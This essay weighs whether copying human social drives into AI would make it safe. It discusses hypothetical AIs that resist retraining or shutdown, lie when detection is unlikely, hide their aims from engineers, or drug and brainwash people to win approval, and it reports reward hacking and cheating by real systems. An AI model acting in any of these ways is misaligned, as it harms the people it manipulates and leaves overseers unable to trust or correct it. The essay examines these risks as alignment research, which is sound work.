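In one network with about 2,100 parameters, the average activity of one unit was 0.003 when neither player was in trouble, 0.054 when Frog was, and 0.039 when Toad was. The increases are 0.051 and 0.036, so the unit's score is 0.036. Wyrick identified four such units among the 17 in the first layer.

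The mirror units, which responded alike to both players' trouble, fed strongly into a unit in the next layer that made Frog leap forward. Leaping gets Frog past rough ground, so this signal made Frog save itself. Two other units in that layer led Frog to help. One relied on first-layer units that responded mainly to Toad's trouble, and the other combined those with mirror units. Wyrick interprets the second as a simple form of empathy. But both routes to helping used information about which player was in trouble, the kind of distinction that self-other overlap training is meant to reduce.

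The mirror pattern was also strongest early in training and faded as the network made fewer mistakes. *I expected quite different argument for empathy*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this may happen because a learner learns to distinguish someone else's situation from its own as it gains experience. Byrnes's proposed circuit for empathy is meant to solve this problem.

The evidence is thin because Wyrick traced these connections in only one network and did not switch any units off to see whether Frog would stop helping. The study also had no comparison group that learned to help without mirror units.

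Even a larger study of this kind would provide little evidence about motivation. Wyrick wrote a rule that labeled the best action in each of about six million game positions, and the networks learned to copy those labels, so it was the rule that determined when Frog should help. Helping also served Frog's own interests, since neither player can advance far while the other is stuck. If Frog could go on alone, a network trained on the best moves in that version of the game might well leave Toad behind, with or without mirror units.

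## Would human-like drives make an AI safe?

Even if neuroscientists found the circuits behind human kindness and engineers could build them into an AI system, it would be unclear whether they should, because people with much the same circuits have done terrible things.

### The one process that has worked

Human development is the only process we know of that produces beings with general intelligence who care about one another, at least some of the time. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes builds on this to argue that if people can bring about a good future, AI systems sufficiently like people could too, and that if people can't, we are in trouble whatever kind of AI anyone builds.

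This shows that human-like AI could turn out well, but not that it probably would. People also restrain one another in ways that copies of an AI system might not. Suppose 1 person in 100 would abuse great power. In a town of 10,000, the other 9,900 people can usually stop the 100 who would. A million copies of one AI system would all start with the same character, so at the same odds there would be a 1% chance that every copy would abuse power, leaving no copies to stop them.

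Byrnes accepts that some people help while others make things worse, and wants to find out why. Personality depends partly on genes, which Byrnes thinks set the strength of each innate drive. Designers could use a theory of how those settings lead to different kinds of adults to decide which settings to copy, but nobody has such a theory yet.

Chen and Macosko also find hope in the brain's design because an animal has many opposing drives that keep one another in check from the start, whereas companies usually adjust a language model's conduct only after training it on text. They suggest that AI may be hard to align partly because its reward functions are much simpler than an animal's. However, a tiger presumably has a complex reward function too, and it is still dangerous to people.

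### People with great power

Some arguments for AI catastrophe assume that machine learning produces alien motives, which would be disastrous in a system with unlimited power. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking personally, pointed out that we wouldn't feel good about a human with unlimited power either. If the power is the main danger, making the AI more human won't remove that danger.

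People don't meet a more modest standard of safety either. Carlsmith notes that they don't let others shut them down and don't like being brainwashed. An AI with the same attitude would resist its engineers' attempts to fix its flaws. Carlsmith would prefer an AI that acts something like a conscientious objector, refusing to take part in anything abhorrent but not resisting retraining or shutdown. Few people would accept those terms for themselves, so the designers would have to depart from the human model here.

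Byrnes would copy only some human drives, leaving out bloodlust, teenage angst and status-seeking. That removes some of the danger. But rulers also do harm out of loyalty to their friends or a wish for admiration, and these motives are close to the drives that Byrnes wants to keep.

Carlsmith would avoid giving any AI unlimited power, and would test each system thoroughly before trusting it with more. If engineers had a simulated human brain, for example, they should get to know the person well before giving them a high-stakes job, and not add an intelligence-enhancing drug on the day. Byrnes expects much less time for such testing, because the first brain-like AGI would already be close to something that could overpower humanity. How humans have behaved with absolute power matters much more if Byrnes is right about how little time there would be.

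### A mind without a body or equals

Human drives developed in creatures that have bodies and grow up slowly among others of about the same strength. Byrnes warns that the same drives might lead to different behavior in an AI.

The body may be the easiest difference to deal with. In *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, Byrnes gives the example of Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed Irish author who had quadriplegia all his life. If some part of having a body turned out to matter, engineers could simulate it, including hormones. But Byrnes is replying to people who think intelligence needs a body, and values might depend on the body in other ways. For example, a child who has been hungry knows something about her friend's hunger that an AI would have to learn secondhand.

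Some people hope that a good upbringing would be enough. *Two paths forward*, another chapter of Byrnes's series, calls it a mistake to think that safety only requires raising an AI in a loving human family. A brain-like AI would keep learning after it left home, just as children who move to a distant city often drop the habits their parents taught them. With a constant learning rate $\alpha$, the share of an original estimate that remains after $n$ experiences is

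$$(1-\alpha)^n$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, less than 1% remains after 500 experiences. Byrnes therefore expects an AI's long-term behavior to depend on its reward function and the real world, and hardly at all on its childhood.

Shard theory suggests a partial reply. Learners help choose their own experiences. For example, someone who values her family may refuse a drug because she foresees what it would do to her. An AI that already cared about people might likewise avoid experiences that would teach it to stop caring, but only if it could recognize them.

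It is harder to give an AI equals. A child who takes all the mangoes soon faces other children who object and can do something about it. An AI that thinks much faster than people and can copy itself may never have that experience.

### Drives that misfire

Even in humans, inborn drives can fail when the surroundings change. Chen and Macosko compare people with caribou, which migrate according to the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the plants grow earlier, but the herds still migrate at the same time of year. Similarly, people's drives for rich food, rest and approval evolved before refined sugar, addictive drugs and social media existed.

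AI systems make a similar error. Chen and Macosko describe one that circled forever in a boat-racing game to collect power-ups, because this scored more than finishing the race. In each case, a capable learner pursues a reward that no longer matches what the reward was for. A powerful AI could change its surroundings far faster than people have, so its drives might misfire sooner.

Sympathy Reward, the drive to see others happy, has an obvious way to misfire. Byrnes expects that an AI with this drive alone might strap everyone down and put them on heroin. Approval Reward, the drive to have others think well of you, is supposed to prevent this, because people would be horrified by the plan. But its effect depends on when the AI counts their opinion. Suppose the AI is choosing between bringing someone a mango and secretly drugging him:

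| Act | Sympathy Reward | Approval if he judges beforehand | Approval if he judges afterwards | Total, judged beforehand | Total, judged afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring a mango | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Drug him | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

An AI that goes by the man's opinion beforehand brings him the mango, but one that goes by his opinion afterwards drugs him, because the drug makes him delighted with everything, including the AI. Byrnes warns that an AI that seeks only people's immediate approval will end up flattering them, and one that seeks only their eventual approval will end up brainwashing them.

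People have both drives and mostly don't drug their friends. Byrnes attributes this to the pride that grows out of approval, and much of Byrnes's worry is about whether that pride would persist in an AI.

### Caring about the wrong things

Byrnes's first concern is that the AI would draw its moral circle, the set of beings whose feelings matter to it, in the wrong place. It might leave people out and care about them as little as most of us care about bacteria, or it might include teddy bears and spend resources on them that people needed.

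In humans, inborn detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving start the process of coming to care about other creatures, but they don't fully determine which ones a person cares about. For example, only some people care about flies. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may change her mind after reading an essay or because her friends have started to care about them.

Byrnes thinks people decide whether to empathize partly based on which option feels better. The child's reward might be −0.8 when she sees her friend crying, but 0 if she manages to think of him as just background noise. She can therefore escape the bad feeling either by helping him or by shutting him out. An AI with Sympathy Reward would have the same incentive to shut people out, and might be better at doing so.

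Engineers could build far more reliable detectors for people than evolution did, and could keep checking what the AI responds to. Byrnes would tune these detectors to humans only and rely on people's concern for animals to benefit them. That would disappoint anyone who thinks people care too little about animals. Better detectors also wouldn't stop an AI from learning to turn its attention away from people.

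### Kindness when nobody could find out

Byrnes's second fear is that human decency depends on the small chance of getting caught. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents this as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist on Byrnes's shoulders.

The pessimist starts with the theory that people mostly do what will bring them status. An AI that wanted admiration would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. Even Byrnes's honesty may be motivated by status, since when he feels tempted to lie, he thinks of the shame of being found out. That shame might not deter a very capable AI, which could think of lies that nobody would ever discover.

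The worry is easy to put in symbols. Someone who cares only about consequences will lie when

$$g > q\,c$$

where $g$ is the gain from the lie, $q$ is the chance of getting caught and $c$ is the cost of being caught. If $g = 1$ and $c = 50$, a person with a 10% chance of getting caught faces an expected cost of 5 and tells the truth. An AI with a 0.1% chance faces an expected cost of 0.05 and lies.

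The optimist replies that approval also produces pride, which doesn't depend on an audience. People care how they would look to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character, whom they can't brainwash into liking them. The pessimist objects that pride needs occasional contact with real people, and that those who live in isolation or hold unchecked power tend to become unhinged. The optimist counters with the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that if people do need this contact, engineers might find the mechanism responsible and adjust it.

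The pessimist doubts that, because an AI could go wrong whether or not it keeps learning. If it keeps learning from signals that mark its acts as honest or dishonest, it may eventually find ways to get the "honest" signal while deceiving people. If it stops learning from them, its idea of honesty stays fixed while the rest of its understanding changes, until the old idea no longer fits. Byrnes finds both options unattractive but leans towards continued learning, which is what people do.

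Finally, the optimist examines the fear of being caught. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet is happy to annoy people by disagreeing in public. So the fear seems to be mainly about failing to be an honest person. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive a huge imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way, such as from a love of understanding things.

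Much of the optimist's evidence is introspection by one unusually scrupulous person. Lee is a weak example too, because he had elections, courts and powerful neighbors to think about. There is also a problem that the symbols make visible. If pride adds a cost $d$ to every lie, whether or not anyone finds out, the condition becomes

$$g > q\,c + d$$

With $d = 2$, the AI no longer tells the lie that would gain it 1, even if $q = 0$. But it would still tell a lie that gained it 3, and a more powerful AI would have more to gain from lying. So pride would have to make the AI refuse to lie however much it would gain. Carlsmith describes a similar case, in which an AI simply rejects certain acts, as some honest people won't lie even to prevent themselves from telling five lies later.

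### When goals crowd out pride

Byrnes's third fear is that, in the long run, an AI's goals about outcomes will override its pride in acting well. The pessimist imagines an AI that wants a world of pure pleasure but also wants to respect social norms. Without ever breaking a norm, it gradually shifts the norms until people accept heroin.

The optimist thinks this assumes pride is shortsighted. An AI that took pride in respecting people would notice that its behavior was gradually changing what they accepted, and would object. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single powerful AI could plan ahead.

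The pessimist then accuses the optimist of inconsistency. The optimist had called pride safe because it concerned how the AI acts now, but now says it also involves planning for the distant future. The optimist answers that people see their lives as stories that include both the present and the future, so someone can want to be kind today and also want to have been a force for good. The pessimist points out that these two desires will sometimes conflict, and that nothing guarantees which will prevail.

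The optimist's last argument is that, at some intermediate strength, Sympathy Reward should influence the AI without overriding everything else. If it were extremely strong, the AI would pursue pleasure ruthlessly, and if it were extremely weak, it would have no effect. The pessimist mostly grants this but notes that nobody knows the right strength.

A stronger version of the pessimist's argument is that the safe range might be very narrow, or might move as the AI becomes more capable and finds more ways to nudge people. A setting that worked in testing could fail later. Carlsmith also accepts that an AI with long-term goals will search for ways around its rules, so the rules have to cover enough of the nearby alternatives, but is less sure that this is very difficult. For example, two people can have slightly different ideas of honesty and both be safe to deal with.

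### Understanding the cortex too soon

Brain-inspired alignment research might also do harm if it speeds up understanding of how the brain learns before researchers know how to reproduce human-like drives. An AI that learned as well as a cortex but had a crude reward function would be capable but uncaring, which is the danger this research is meant to prevent. Byrnes argues in *Two subsystems* that researchers could plausibly understand the learning subsystem well enough to build AGI within a decade or two.

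Suppose researchers would need 10 years to work out the learning subsystem and 15 to solve the reward problem, leaving a dangerous gap of five years. Research that shortened both by 20%, to 8 and 12 years, would reduce the gap to four years. Shortening only the work on the learning subsystem by 20% would widen it to seven. If researchers instead solved the reward problem in nine years and the learning subsystem still took 10, there would be no gap.

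Byrnes's work fits the last case best, because it focuses on the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contribute goals more than intelligence. The separation isn't perfect, since his account of social drives also has to explain how those drives exchange signals with the cortex. Other proposals, such as detailed brain simulations, would probably reveal at least as much about learning as about reward.

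A gap would be hard to manage. Byrnes expects other groups to catch up with the first brain-like AGI within a year or two, partly because most people working towards it are committed to publishing their ideas and code. Byrnes also thinks most of them dismiss the risk of extinction. Early accidents might not warn them either. Today, if a reinforcement-learning system does the wrong thing, engineers switch it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes thinks this will keep working and producing impressive results until a system is good enough at planning to hide its aims from the engineers.

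### Sharing our goals without sharing our features

A different objection comes from Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT. In *Beneficial Misalignment*, Cheung (2026) argues that engineers should stop treating similarity to the brain as a measure of progress once AI surpasses people. Cheung uses "misalignment" to mean representations that differ from ours, and wants AI to achieve the goals we care about, such as cures and discoveries, in whatever way works best.

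Cheung's main example is the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, and the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move astonished experts and helped it win the game. The chance that a human would have played that move was about 1 in 10,000. A program that had to think like a person would probably never have found it.

Cheung also worked on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that capable networks will come to represent the world in similar ways. The two ideas are compatible if networks become more like one another but less like the brain. Linsley and colleagues' finding that the most accurate vision networks match monkey neurons less well would be consistent with that, although the human scans are evidence against it.

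This argument is persuasive about capability but less so about safety, because the rules of Go define a win exactly and nobody has comparable rules for treating people well. If an AI shared human concepts, engineers could also more easily find whatever in it corresponds to harm. Cheung's objection applies mainly to making networks' features more brain-like for its own sake. It has little force against Byrnes's proposal to copy part of a reward function to give an AI better goals.

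### What language models already get from people

Engineers may not need human-like drives if they can get good conduct more easily. Current language models have no copy of the human reward function, yet they are usually considerate. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) came about because the interviewer was surprised at how capable Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become while staying friendly and open to correction.

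In Carlsmith's explanation, a language model trained on human text has concepts of good and bad conduct before anyone tries to shape its goals. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. Turning such a model into a reasonable assistant has not proved very hard, and Carlsmith thinks people who count alignment failures as evidence should count this too.

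Two studies from 2026, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* and *AI Revealed Preferences*, support the claim that human text and post-training can produce much of the conduct people want, along with human weaknesses such as avoiding unwelcome truths. They provide less evidence about the models' goals.

Byrnes agrees that today's language models are mostly mild, and explains why in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). Pretraining makes a model more likely to produce a word in the contexts where it has seen that word, so it copies people without needing a desire to. Brains have no such mechanism. If a child sees a boy wait in line and then get ice cream, she learns that waiting leads to ice cream, but she will join the line only if she wants some or wants to do what he does.

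To show how much pretraining contributes, Byrnes imagines asking a model for a difficult mathematical proof. The chances below are Byrnes's guesses. The last column gives each improvement in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance.

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof | Improvement in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10^{-50}$ | |
| Pretraining on text | 0.1% | 156 |
| Training on ratings | 1% | 3.3 |
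| Training on answers a program can check | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies 95% of the total, which suggests that post-training mostly selects among things the model could already do. But a few bits can greatly change a model's behavior. A small amount of training on insecure code, for example, made GPT-4o hostile in unrelated conversations.

Byrnes also thinks the two kinds of post-training affect behavior differently. Suppose 60% of a pretrained model's behavior is reliably nice, 2% is nice only until the model has a chance to cheat, and 38% is rude or incoherent. Training on ratings removes the last group, so the first two make up about 97% and 3% of what remains. Their ratio stays the same because raters can't tell them apart. Training that rewards correct answers by any means could then raise the deceptive share. In 2025, Byrnes pointed to users' reports that newer reasoning models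 lied and cheated more, though some of that came from faulty training tasks that engineers could fix.

### Why that may not carry over

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes traces impressive abilities to two main sources. An AI can imitate skilled people and pick up some of their decency, or it can search for whatever actions lead to a desired result. The second method is ruthless by default. It turns "lying is bad" into "getting caught lying is bad", and the wish to make someone happy into a reason to drug them. An AI that learned only this way would treat people like any other part of its surroundings, unless its reward function gave it a reason to care. Such a system might need something like human social drives.

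Byrnes expects AI to end up relying on the second method because imitation can't go far enough. Over thousands of years, humans invented language, science and industry without outside help. Byrnes doubts that millions of language models sealed in a simulated world for as long could do the same, because they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up. If they kept what worked, their behavior would depend more and more on results and less on the human text they started with.

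A commenter on the essay replied that people also judge ideas by results, but their social instincts keep them from becoming ruthless. An AI that imitated people well enough might copy both their inventiveness and their restraint. Byrnes answered that language models can imitate someone who has studied a subject for a month, but not the general process by which a month of study changes a person.

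Language models have since gone well beyond existing human knowledge, especially in mathematics, which makes it harder to argue that imitation will keep them near it. This doesn't refute Byrnes, who allows that someone might extend language models much further by training them on results, and expects that they would then become ruthless too. Carlsmith is less sure, because a model that starts with human concepts and a human-like character might keep them as it improves.

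Carlsmith also warns that a human-like character could cause problems. A person in an AI's position, constantly tested, retrained and copied, would have good reason to object, and many safety measures would be wrong to use on a human. A model that had learned from people how to react to such treatment might react the same way.

Companies could test part of this disagreement now by giving copies of one pretrained model different amounts of training on results, then comparing how often each copy cheats when it seems that nobody will notice. If Byrnes is right, more of this training should lead to more cheating, even after engineers have fixed the faulty tasks.
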